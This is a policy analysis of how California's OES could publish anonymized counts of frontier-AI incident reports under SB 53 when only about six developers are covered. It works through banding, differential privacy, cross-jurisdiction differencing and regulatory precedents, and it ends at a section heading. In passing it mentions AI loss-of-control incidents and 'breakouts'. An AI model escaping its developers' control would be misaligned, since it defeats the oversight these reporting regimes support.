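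The U.S. Code's *Title 50* gives companies four reporting formats. In the most detailed, a company reports several categories of request every six months, in bands of 1,000. It can use bands of 500 if it merges some categories, 250 if it reports all requests as a single number, and 100 if it reports that single number once a year instead of twice.

All of these bands start at zero. Judge Bress, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, gives the example of a company that received one FISA order for the content of messages, three for other data and no national security letters. Under the second format, it would report 0 to 499 for each category. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2024), a company that reports one category has to report every category in its chosen format, even those with no requests.

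Twitter wanted to publish the exact number of surveillance requests it had received, including zero where that was true, or narrower bands such as 1 to 24. The FBI refused, and a federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2023. The government argued that finer detail would show adversaries where surveillance might be taking place. The main problem with a band of 1 to 24 is that it reveals that the company received at least one request.

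OES has the reverse problem, since it wants to publish a count without naming the company, but the same device would work. If OES printed "0 to 4" whenever the total was four or less, readers couldn't tell whether anyone had filed. In the example with one report every ten years, the probability that A filed would stay at about 4%. Without a confirmed incident, journalists would have nothing to ask about and rival firms would have nothing to deny. As with any ambiguous zero, OES would have to use the band in years with no reports too.

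Banding would hide much more in OES's reports than it does in the surveillance statistics. When a company receives thousands of requests, a band of 100 still shows roughly how many. But under the current law, a band of 0 to 4 would probably cover every total OES reports for years, so the Legislature would see the same entry whether there had been no incidents or four fatal ones.

The surveillance law also requires delays. A company that publishes an annual report in bands of 100 must wait until at least a year after the period it covers. In the more detailed half-yearly formats, a company can't include new surveillance orders about a newly covered service until 540 days after it receives them. OES has little room for such delays, because each annual report must cover the incidents reviewed since the last one.

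### Random noise

In 2007, the Census Bureau began adding noise to County Business Patterns by multiplying figures by random factors, most of which changed them by less than 5%. A change that small can hide a large factory's exact payroll, but 5% of four incidents is 0.2, so anyone could round the result back to four. OES would need noise that doesn't shrink with the count.

Differential privacy provides a way to decide how much noise to add. Imagine two versions of OES's files that are identical except that one includes all of Firm A's reports and the other includes none of them. A publication method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S:

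P(result in S, with A's reports) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without A's reports)

The same must hold with the two versions swapped, and for every other firm. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the publication reveals nothing about A. If ε is 1, including A's reports makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

To meet this standard, OES first has to set a maximum number of reports, m, that it will count from any one firm. Removing a firm can then change the total by at most m, which is the total's **sensitivity**. OES adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true total is T and the noise has scale b, the probability density of publishing y is:

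(1/2b) × e^(−|y − T|/b)

Let T′ be the total without Firm A. Dividing the density with A by the density without A gives:

e^((|y − T′| − |y − T|)/b)

The distances from y to T and from y to T′ can't differ by more than the distance between T and T′, which is at most m. So the ratio is at most e^(m/b). The standard allows a ratio of up to e^ε, and OES matches that limit by setting b = m/ε.

If OES counts up to three reports per firm and sets ε to 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 3 and a standard deviation of √2 times that, or about 4.2. If the true total were four, the published number would be wrong by more than four about 26% of the time and negative about 13% of the time. OES could replace negative numbers with zero without weakening the guarantee, but its published totals would then be too high on average.

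Readers learn less about the filer. If firms file independently, publication multiplies the odds that A filed by at most e^ε. The table compares the methods for a year in which OES reviews one incident and readers initially think there is a 4% probability that A filed.

| What OES publishes | Probability that A filed | What readers learn about the total |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total, 1 | 43% | Exactly one incident |
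| Nothing, because fewer than three firms contributed | 44% | One or two firms filed |
| 0, after rounding to the nearest five | 4% | Two or fewer |
| A band of 0 to 4 | 4% | Four or fewer |
| A noisy total, m = 3 and ε = 1 | At most 11% | The total to within about 9, 95% of the time |
| A noisy total, m = 3 and ε = 3 | At most 47% | The total to within about 3, 95% of the time |

At ε = 3 the total is more useful, but the guarantee no longer prevents readers from becoming as confident about whether A filed as the exact count would make them. The guarantee also limits only what the publication adds to readers' existing beliefs. If they already thought there was a 95% chance that A had filed, noise would not make them doubt it.

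### Why a different cap does not help

OES could reduce the noise by lowering m, but then it would have to ignore some reports. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for business data, using an example that includes four shops with 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees. If an agency counted at most 1,000 employees per shop, the noise added to the four shops' total at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, more than the true total of 1,020. If it lowered the cap to 10, the noise would be small, but the total would fall to 30 because the agency would count only 10 of the largest shop's employees.

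The same thing could happen with incidents. If one developer filed 20 reports and OES capped each firm at three, 17 would be left out of the total before OES added any noise. OES would also have to choose the cap without looking at the year's filings, since a cap based on them could reveal how many the firm with the most reports had filed.

No cap on incidents per firm solves the problem when there are so few firms. If all n firms report the maximum of m incidents, the total is n × m. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 × m, so even the largest possible total is only n/1.4 times the noise, whatever the cap. That ratio is about 4 for six firms and more than 4,000 for 6,000 firms. Differential privacy needs many firms, because extra incidents from the same six can't raise the ratio above about 4.

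OES could protect single incidents instead of whole firms. Removing one incident changes the total by one, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation of the noise would fall to 1.4. But a firm with three reports would have a privacy loss of 3, so its odds could rise by a factor of 20. This protection is as weak as in the last row of the table, and firms with more reports would have even less.

Researchers have proposed several compromises for business data, where a few firms often dominate. Seeman and colleagues' approach gives larger records weaker protection. In one of their examples, a business with 150 employees has three times the privacy loss of one with 50. If applied to incident reports, this approach would give less protection to firms that filed more, though those firms might have the most to hide. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) develops methods of the same type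 and tests them on 323,402 simulated business records, a very different setting from a table about six developers.

Webb and colleagues reject such unequal protection because it is hard to justify to policymakers. But they agree that standard differential privacy, which hides whether a business is in the data, makes business statistics useless. They argue that this protection is usually unnecessary because people already know that a business such as Disneyland exists and has employees. Their method instead hides a business's exact size within a range that is wider for larger businesses.

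With the illustrative settings, the range for a value of 1 runs from 0.25 to 2.25. That would help to hide whether a firm had filed one report or two, but whether it had filed at all would have weaker protection because the range excludes zero. The privacy loss for telling a firm with four reports apart from a firm with none would be four times the basic level. The method therefore has the same gap as the p% rule.

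### Merging categories and years

Merging categories is the simplest way to get more firms into each cell. If OES published only the right-hand column of the example table, with totals of 2, 4 and 5, readers would no longer learn which incidents involved internal use. In the earlier example, where an incident's kind, setting and half-year pointed to Firm D, merging all three would bring D's probability back to 7%.

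OES would have to merge the same categories in everything it publishes. If the annual report gave the number of incidents by kind, and a briefing to legislators split one of those kinds by setting, readers could combine the two to reconstruct the detail. Publishing both sets of totals from the example table without the interior cells would be safer. The number of internal loss-of-control incidents could then be anything from 0 to 4, the same range as when OES hid four cells.

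Merging categories also reduces the noise in the total. If OES added noise to each of the six interior cells, each would need the full standard deviation of 4.2, because a firm might have filed all three of its reports in that cell. The noise in the sum of the six cells would then have a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 4.2 if OES published only the overall total.

Merging years can have a larger effect on the number of contributors. Suppose the six firms together file an average of one report a year, in the same proportions as before. A single year's total would have at least three contributors only about 3% of the time, compared with about 61% for a five-year total. Readers would also find it harder to match a five-year count to any one event in the news. But merging years protects A, the most frequent filer, much less than it protects individual incidents. A would have filed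 at least once in 88% of five-year periods, so readers would be more confident that it had contributed something.

Annual publication also weakens differential privacy, because privacy losses add up. If OES publishes a noisy total every year with ε = 1, the guarantee for A's reports in any one year stays at 1, since no other year's total includes them. But after five years the privacy loss for A's whole record is 5, so the odds that A has ever filed could rise by a factor of up to 148. To keep the five-year loss at 1, OES would have to set ε to 0.2 each year. With a cap of three reports per firm per year, the noise in each total would then have a standard deviation of about 21.

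A single five-year total would be more accurate because noise would be added only once. If OES counted up to 15 reports per firm over the period, the standard deviation would again be about 21, compared with about 47 for the sum of five annual totals. That much noise would still obscure a five-year total of 20. OES could reduce the standard deviation to 4.2 by counting at most three reports per firm over the five years. That limit might be enough under the current law, but it would discard many reports if the Legislature broadened the definition of an incident.

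Publishing a rolling multi-year total each year would not protect the filers. The first report can cover only the period since the law took effect. If the second gave a combined total for that period and the following year, anyone could subtract the first total to get the new year's exact count. Separate five-year blocks would avoid this, but OES would have to leave the incident count out of four in every five annual reports, which would be hard to reconcile with SB 53's annual reporting duty.

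## How do other regulators publish data from a few firms?

Several US agencies publish statistics or case reports from companies that want some of their data kept secret. Most of these agencies cover more companies than OES does, or have less information to withhold. The closest comparison is telephone outage reporting.

### Telephone outages and the four-provider rule

Phone companies must notify the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) of a large network outage, generally within two hours of determining that it is reportable. During disasters, many also report the state of their equipment through a second system. The FCC presumes both kinds of filing are confidential, for reasons of national security and commercial competition.

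The FCC's order *Disruptions to Communications* (2021) lets federal, state and tribal agencies that deal with emergencies see the filings and publish outage statistics that combine data from at least four providers. The regulation itself, the eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), requires the information to be "aggregated and anonymized", as SB 53 does, but it also specifies that no provider can be identifiable "by name or in substance". A similar definition in SB 53 would have settled the argument between the weak and strong readings.

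The FCC set the minimum at four contributors because companies know their regional competitors well, and with fewer contributors one might work out another's figures. Even with four, an agency can't publish a total if one provider accounts for an overwhelming share of it, because the agency has to ensure that nobody can derive any single company's information. An agency that fails to do so can lose its access to the filings.

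The rule's main drawback is its effect on places with little competition. California's utilities commission objected that many areas have only two major wireline companies, so the public there would get no statistics. The FCC replied that the danger of disclosure outweighed the benefit because emergency agencies would still have the data. It also rejected a proposal to show withheld data to researchers and public interest groups under a protective order. The FCC's reply would be less convincing for SB 53, because OES may share filings with legislators but doesn't have to.

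The minimum applies to the providers that filed, not to every provider in an area. In the FCC's example, an area has two wireline and two wireless providers, and an outage affects only the wireline ones. Only two providers file, so agencies can't publish the combined figure.

This rule would be severe if applied to AI developers. In the earlier example of six firms that together file seven reports a year, four or more firms would file in only about 40% of years. If the six together filed one report a year, four or more would file in only about one year in 430, and even a five-year total would include four firms only 23% of the time. Read literally, the rule would also prevent OES from announcing a zero, since a zero includes no firm's filings.

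In 2025 the FCC proposed removing barriers to sharing outage information with state agencies, but the four-provider minimum was still in the regulations in August 2026.

### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a federal law from 2022, uses almost the same words as SB 53. The law, codified in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to publish quarterly reports of "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations" based on the incidents organizations report. The provision sets no minimum number of contributors and no test for whether a report is anonymous.

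That vagueness is probably acceptable for CISA, because its proposed reporting rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, according to its 2024 estimate. A statement that several hospitals had suffered ransomware attacks would reveal very little about which hospitals they were. A description of an attack on an unusual kind of industrial equipment might still identify the victim, but CISA could usually omit that detail and still have plenty to report.

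CIRCIA also gives Congress more information than it gives the public. Every month, CISA must brief congressional leaders and two committees on the number of reports received, how many were voluntary, and any trends. Part of the briefing can be classified. SB 53 requires no such regular briefing.

A separate part of the U.S. Code requires CISA to publish how many times it has requested information or issued a subpoena under the law, after anonymizing any information about victims. CISA uses these powers when it suspects that an organization failed to report. A similar count in California would cover the state's actions rather than developers' incidents, and it would help answer the complaint that nobody knows whether companies are complying. With only six developers, though, publishing even one subpoena would lead people to guess who received it.

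None of this has been tested in practice. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the reporting rule, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

### Hospitals and pilots

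Hospitals and doctors can send confidential reports of medical errors to patient safety organizations, which analyze them and suggest improvements. Federal rules in the eCFR protect both the healthcare provider and the person who made the report, and allow two ways to anonymize the information for release.

One way is for an expert in statistical methods to determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying the provider or reporter is "very small". The expert must consider other reasonably available information as well as the release itself, and must document the analysis. The other way is to delete every identifier on a list, which includes names, most locations smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. An organization can't rely on these deletions if it actually knows that the recipient could use what remains to identify someone.

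The deletions would help OES somewhat. In the earlier example, an incident's kind, setting and half-year identified Firm D with certainty. If OES gave only the year, Firm C would be a candidate again and D's probability would fall to 33%. That is not a very small risk, so the expert would probably refuse to approve the release. The actual-knowledge condition could also block the release, since OES staff read the news and would recognize some of the incidents.

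OES could copy one feature of the expert's test no matter how many firms there are. The test requires an agency to decide whom it is trying to stop from identifying the source of the data. Rival developers would be anticipated recipients of anything OES posts online. If OES wrote down its analysis, someone could later check whether it had considered rivals.

In aviation, by contrast, the regulator never handles the identified reports. Since the 1970s, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report hazards and mistakes (NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*). The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes NASA responsible for receiving, analyzing and de-identifying the reports (*Advisory Circular 00-46D*). NASA removes the names of people and companies and other identifying information. In the public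 database, it usually gives the month and a six-hour block instead of the exact date and time, and often replaces the airport's code with "ZZZ".

According to NASA, its Aviation Safety Reporting System received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and has never revealed a reporter's identity. That record is about protecting the identities of people more than companies. An airline flies thousands of flights a month, so a pilot's account of a missed radio call could have come from almost any of them.

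Two features of the system would be hard to transfer to SB 53. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, so it cannot leak the reporter's identity later, whereas California cannot enforce the law without knowing who filed. NASA's protection also does not cover accidents and crimes, and NASA refers those reports to other authorities without de-identifying them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and names the airline. Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require actual harm, so they are more like the accidents aviation handles openly than the near misses it keeps anonymous.

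### Minerals and energy

The US Geological Survey, which has published statistics about tiny industries for decades, prints a "W" in its annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries* where a figure would disclose a company's proprietary data. In recent editions, it has withheld US production of boron, which two companies mine in southern California, and of lithium, which came mainly from one operation in Nevada. For lithium, the Survey also leaves the United States out of the world total so readers can't recover the missing figure by subtraction.

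The summaries don't include a numerical test for withholding a figure, and the Survey doesn't always withhold one when there is only one producer. One company mines nearly all US rare earths, and the Survey publishes the tonnage. This probably does the company little harm, because it is publicly traded and already reports its production to investors.

The Survey publishes how many companies mine boron and where, and withholds only how much they produce. This approach is of little use to OES, which may need to hide whether a developer had an incident at all. In some years, the Survey has withheld the amount of boron produced but still reported that production rose. OES couldn't safely do the same in the year after a count of zero, because reporting an increase would reveal that someone had filed.

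The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects US energy statistics, once decided that publishing detailed figures was worth the risk of revealing a company's data. In February 2004 it published two notices together, starting with *Notice; Energy Information Administration Surveys* (2004). The second covered three surveys of companies that made or traded solar collectors, solar cells and geothermal heat pumps. The EIA would protect financial figures, such as the value of shipments, but would not apply disclosure limits to other figures, such as the number of units shipped. It still promised not to release any company's answers linked to its name.

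The EIA acknowledged that if fewer than three companies contributed to a figure, or one or two dominated it, a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate what a particular company had reported. But the industries were so small that the usual protections would have removed much of the detail that Congress and other users needed. The EIA's later *Policy Statement: Disclosure Limitation Policy for Statistical Information Based on Survey Data* discusses the same trade-off for alternative fuels and the vehicles that use them.

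This is the clearest official precedent for the weak reading of "anonymized". The EIA had a better case for it than OES would, though, because revealing how many heat pumps a company shipped helps its rivals but doesn't embarrass the company.

The EIA seems to have become more cautious about solar equipment since then. *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews* (Kinyon, 2024), a presentation by an EIA statistician, describes software that since February 2019 has selected which cells to withhold from the annual report on solar module shipments. The annual report includes figures the EIA has already published monthly, so the EIA has to protect the two sets of tables together.

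Kinyon also explains that the EIA tells companies when it will apply disclosure limits to statistics based on their answers. OES could do the same in its reporting form, even without a perfect method for limiting disclosure. A developer would then know, before writing its "short and plain statement", whether the state promises to hide its identity or only to leave out its name. Some of the EIA's legal protections can also have time limits, which might suit incident reports that become less sensitive once the developer fixes the flaw.

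### When agencies ask for permission

An agency that can't safely publish a figure can ask the companies that supplied the data to waive their confidentiality protection. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's 2005 report, waivers are most useful in small surveys, or where only a few cells are unsafe, because the agency needs only a few signatures. Companies are likely to sign only if they don't consider the data very sensitive. In surveys covered by the main federal confidentiality law for statistics, the EIA can release identifiable data with the respondent's informed consent. The patient-safety rule in the eCFR requires a signed authorization from every provider identified in the material.

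Requiring both signatures is important when a cell has two contributors, because each could subtract its own figure from the published total to get the other's.

With about six developers, OES could easily ask all of them for waivers. But waivers for individual incidents could expose the firms that refuse. Suppose OES counts three incidents, and A lets OES disclose that A filed exactly two of them. Even though B and C haven't agreed to any disclosure, in the six-firm example the probability that B filed the third rises from 29% to 50%, and the probability that C did rises from 14% to 25%.

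If firms consented in advance, that would avoid some of this. In 2016 the largest US wireless carriers agreed to let the FCC publish the number of cell sites out of service in each county during a disaster, with all the carriers' figures added together. The FCC kept that arrangement when it adopted the four-provider rule. AI developers could likewise agree on the format of OES's table before any of them knew which firms would appear in it. A developer that expected to file often would have the most reason to refuse, but refusing in advance would reveal less than refusing just after an incident.

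### The antitrust safe harbor

Until 2023, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a well-known numerical antitrust rule for surveys of healthcare providers' prices and wages. The agencies told providers that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to include data from at least five providers, with no provider accounting for more than 25% of the statistic, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's prices or wages. Companies in other industries often followed the same conditions.

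These conditions kept companies' data confidential to protect customers and workers rather than the companies themselves, since competitors that can see one another's prices and wages may stop competing on them.

The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. A senior Justice Department official argued that data aggregation, machine learning and pricing algorithms had undermined the assumption that three-month-old data was harmless. Any fixed threshold that OES adopted could become outdated in the same way. An AI agent can already search news reports and court records for a match to an anonymous incident far faster than the people agencies had in mind when they wrote these rules.

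The thresholds also work badly for small counts. The lowest passing total is five, with one incident from each of five firms. With only six firms, a total of seven can never pass, because at least one firm must have filed two incidents, or 29% of the total. Most larger totals would also fail in the six-firm example, because Firm A files 43% of the incidents on average.

### Systems that name the firm

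Some safety regulators name the company in the data they publish. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems. It publishes the reports with the company's name, the vehicle's make and model, and the month and city of the crash. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA also removes personal information, such as the exact address.

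The confidentiality claims can leave very little useful information in the published reports. Tesla has withheld the written accounts of many of its crashes, so readers know that a Tesla crashed but not why. NHTSA warns that the totals are not adjusted for how far each company's vehicles drive, and that several reports may concern the same crash. Readers can therefore compare the named firms, but the comparisons are not necessarily fair. Incident totals for named AI companies would also be hard to compare fairly, because companies differ in how closely they monitor their models.

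Nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of significant events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type. The NRC generally posts the notices online with the plant's name, the time and a description. It withholds sensitive security information and protects individuals' privacy. For example, a notice might report that a supervisor at a named plant failed an alcohol test but leave out the supervisor's name. If a plant later concludes that an event wasn't reportable, the NRC marks the notice as retracted. A regulator that publishes an anonymous table can't clear a company this way, because the original entry didn't name the company.

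SB 53's list of information to leave out of the annual report looks much like what these two agencies redact. Unlike them, OES can't name the companies, because SB 53 requires the information to be "anonymized." Another California agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, has posted collision reports from driverless-car testing under the manufacturers' names.

The systems differ as much in what they protect as in the numbers they use:

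| System | What it protects | Minimum number of firms | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC outage data shared with other agencies | Providers' identities and data | 4 | Combined figures |
| CIRCIA | Identities of organizations that report attacks | None in the statute | Quarterly findings, once reporting begins |
| Patient-safety rule | Identities of providers and reporters | None | De-identified data |
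| NASA aviation reports | Identities of people and companies | None | De-identified accounts |
| Geological Survey | Amounts produced | Not stated in the summaries | Totals, or a "W" |
| EIA renewable equipment, 2004 policy | Financial figures | None for units shipped | Detailed unit counts |
| Antitrust safe harbor, until 2023 | Competition | 5, none above 25% | Survey averages, if released |
| NHTSA crash reports | Business secrets and personal details | None | Named reports |
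| NRC event notices | Security and personal details | None | Named reports |

CISA, NASA and the patient safety organizations can hide who had an incident because they draw on thousands of possible sources. The Geological Survey and the EIA collect data from only a handful of companies, but those companies are already publicly known to mine boron or ship solar panels. Only the FCC regularly has to hide which of a few firms reported a failure. When there are too few firms, it withholds the statistics from the public but still gives officials access to the filings. OES could adopt the FCC's definition of anonymity and its separate access for officials, but the FCC's four-firm minimum would leave OES with almost nothing to publish.

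## Does combining reports from several jurisdictions hide the filer?

Combining OES's incident reports with those from other jurisdictions would hide a filer better only if it increased the number of firms that could have filed, and the other reporting systems mostly cover the same developers. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like SB 53, the EU already requires incident reports, and the White House is setting up a federal reporting process. If OES could add their incidents to its own, it could still more easily meet a rule like the FCC's four-firm minimum.

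### How many firms would pooling add?

The six firms from the earlier example together file seven reports a year, three of them from Firm A. Suppose a second state covers the same firms, and each firm reports every incident to both states. If the states remove duplicates, their combined total equals California's. If they don't, the total doubles, but anyone who knows about the double filing can halve it.

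Now suppose the second jurisdiction also covers two new firms, G and H. How much they help depends on how often they file:

| Combined report covers | A filed the only incident | A filed at least one of three | Four or more firms file in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same six firms | 43% | 81% | 40% |
| Six firms plus G and H, 0.1 reports a year each | 42% | 80% | 48% |
| Six firms plus G and H, one report a year each | 33% | 70% | 81% |

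Two active new firms would make a rule like the FCC's much easier to satisfy, but A would still be the obvious guess. To halve the 43%, the new firms would have to file seven reports a year between them, as many as the original six firms file together.

Including reports from New York and Illinois would add almost no developers to the pool, because both states copy California's thresholds for computing and revenue. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have a similar structure, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, but a developer that sells worldwide would then report the same incident in more places.

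Including EU reports would add some firms, because the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. But the lower threshold also adds smaller models from firms that California already covers. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, so some of the incidents the EU adds to a joint count could be Anthropic's.

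Even if the new firms filed reports, they would protect A only if the joint count replaced California's own. If OES published both, readers could use California's count instead. OES might argue that a joint table satisfies SB 53, which doesn't expressly require a separate total for California, but legislators who wanted to know how many reports were filed under their own law would probably object.

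### What will New York and Illinois publish?

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

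The enacted texts, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use SB 53's phrase "anonymized and aggregated information" for their annual reports, and neither defines it. Both exempt developers' filings from public records requests, and both repeat California's list of matters to leave out of the report. The differences are mostly in timing and administration:

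| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| First annual report due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Reviews it should cover | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Official list of large developers | None required | Published | Published |

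New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. These lists will make it easier to identify who filed an incident report, because observers now have to guess which firms SB 53 covers. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue won't be listed, although they too must report incidents.

Both states' annual reports must also discuss developments relevant to the law. If New York reports one incident and describes a well-known break-in on the next page, many readers will connect the two, even if the break-in is not the incident counted.

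Illinois adds another source of outside information from 2028, when each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report under its own name. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, so even a redacted passage could suggest that the company had an incident that year.

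New York's law gives the state's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, general power to make rules. The office could use that power to define "anonymized", which might make New York the first of the three states to choose between the weak and strong readings.

### What do the EU and federal systems publish?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 55 places the information under the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets and public security, among other things. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, as Kodama and Chen explain. The incident provisions of the Act and the code do not appear to require the AI Office to publish statistics, so a joint table might depend on the office's willingness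 to supply figures.

Confidential filing did not keep OpenAI's name out of the news. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, and that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

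The federal rules are even less settled. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force called incident disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement gave no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Separate voluntary guidance lets companies share control incidents and near misses with NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (Hoefer). In November the task force reportedly urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, for at least 12 months (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). It was still working on the reporting process then, and no rules on publishing the results had appeared by early December.

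Without such rules, a federal count could become public informally. If an official told a congressional hearing that the task force had received 12 reports, readers could compare that number with California's, even if nobody had checked whether the comparison could identify a filer.

The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would replace state rules on incident reporting, including those of all three states, with a federal system. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to the Commerce Department, and would have to report weight theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. That would probably lead to many more reported incidents, and readers could no longer subtract one state's count from another's. But the bill would also create a public registry of the larger developers, and it keeps the 10^26 threshold,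 so the set of developers that could have filed a report would hardly change.

### How does subtraction expose a filer?

Differencing works between reports as well as within one table. Suppose California reports four incidents for 2027, and a joint report with a second jurisdiction shows five separate incidents for the same year. The fifth must have been filed only under the second jurisdiction's law. If Firm G is the only firm that law covers and SB 53 doesn't, the extra incident is probably G's.

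Each report could pass a disclosure test by itself. If three firms filed California's four incidents and G filed the fifth, both totals have at least three contributors, but the difference between them comes from G alone.

If the second jurisdiction also publishes its own total, readers learn more. Say that total is four as well. Let x be the number of incidents counted only in California, y the number counted only in the second jurisdiction, and z the number counted in both:

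x + z = 4
y + z = 4
x + y + z = 5

The only solution is x = 1, y = 1 and z = 3. Before the joint total came out, z could have been anything from 0 to 4.

The three states cover nearly the same firms, but other differences between their laws could isolate one firm. For example, California and New York both let a developer follow an approved federal rule instead of their own, but only New York requires copies of the federal reports. Suppose both states approve the same federal rule and only Firm D uses it. D's incidents would disappear from California's count but could still appear in New York's, so subtracting California's count from New York's would leave D's.

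A reader would need to know that D had made this choice. Developers must declare it to OES. The public records exemption in section 22757.13, as copied on the legal website Counsel Stack, lists incident reports, risk assessments and employee reports but not these declarations. A journalist could therefore request the declarations, although OES might find another ground for refusing.

Geography could also make California's count higher than New York's, because New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while SB 53's reporting duty has no equivalent limit. If California reports four incidents and New York three, the incident missing from New York's count may involve an unreleased model that the developer used only at its offices elsewhere. Readers could then infer that the incident probably involved internal use, even if OES had merged parts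 of its table to hide that.

### When does subtraction mislead?

The same calculation can point to the wrong firm if the reports count incidents differently. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on December 20, 2027. It has about three days to tell New York but until January 4 to tell California. New York could finish its review before the new year and include the incident in its January 2028 report, while California would include it a year later. A reader comparing the two January 2028 reports would find an extra incident in New York's that had nothing to do with which firms each law covers.

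Delays like this can easily outweigh the evidence against G. In the example with totals of four and five, suppose G files an average of 0.1 reports a year, and an average of 0.3 incidents a year appear in the joint report but miss California's because OES hasn't finished reviewing them. If both numbers follow independent Poisson distributions, the probability that a single extra incident is G's is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If the delayed incidents come from the six original firms in their usual proportions, A is more likely to be the source, at 32%. But if late reviews add an average of only 0.02 incidents a year, G's probability rises to 83%.

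Equal totals can mislead too. If California and New York each count four incidents, each state's four could include one that the other hadn't reviewed, yet many readers will assume the incidents are the same.

The three states at least share a definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. A comparison with the EU or the federal channel would be much less reliable, because the EU counts serious disruption to critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches, and the federal guidance counts control incidents that affect nobody outside the company. If the EU recorded six incidents and California one, the extra five could all have come from firms that SB 53 covers. Agencies may also differ in how they divide events such as Anthropic's 20 visa applications into separate incidents.

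These mismatches give firms some protection, because careful readers can't be sure what a difference means. Less careful readers may still blame G.

### What would coordination require?

The agencies would first need a shared disclosure rule, because the least protective report determines how well a filer is hidden. Suppose California prints "0 to 4" for 2027 and an exact count of three for 2028, and Illinois then publishes an exact total of five for the two years. If both states counted the same incidents, readers can work out that there were two in 2027.

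The agencies would also need to count the same incidents over the same period. All three laws count incidents by when a state reviews them, so the agencies could agree on a date by which each would finish its reviews. Illinois would have to decide which review to use, since its law counts incidents reviewed by either its emergency management agency or its Attorney General. Developers could put the same reference number on every filing about one event to help the agencies remove duplicates.

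Finally, someone would have to check each planned release against everything the other jurisdictions had already published. The checker could treat each published total as an equation, as in the example with x, y and z, and calculate the range of values each unpublished number could take. If a new total would expose an unpublished number, the agency could merge categories or use a wider band.

New York can legally share filings more easily than California or Illinois can. The New York State Senate text allows the office to send incident reports to other governmental entities. California can send them to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which may not include agencies in other states. The Illinois General Assembly used nearly the same wording but capitalized "State", which suggests it meant Illinois's own agencies.

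Sharing filings could also weaken confidentiality. California's records exemption covers reports submitted to OES under SB 53, but it is unclear whether it also covers a copy sent by New York. The agencies could avoid much of this problem by exchanging draft tables instead of filings, though they would still need a way to identify duplicates.

None of this has to be ready for California's first report, which covers a year when no other state was collecting incident reports. The first overlapping reports are due on January 1, 2028, when California and New York should both publish figures for 2027.

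## Should the filer's identity be protected at all?

Hiding which developer filed a report deprives the public of information and may not work with so few developers. SB 53 requires OES to anonymize its annual report. How thoroughly OES should do so, which the law doesn't specify, and whether the Legislature should keep the requirement both depend on what anonymity achieves.

### The case for protecting the filer

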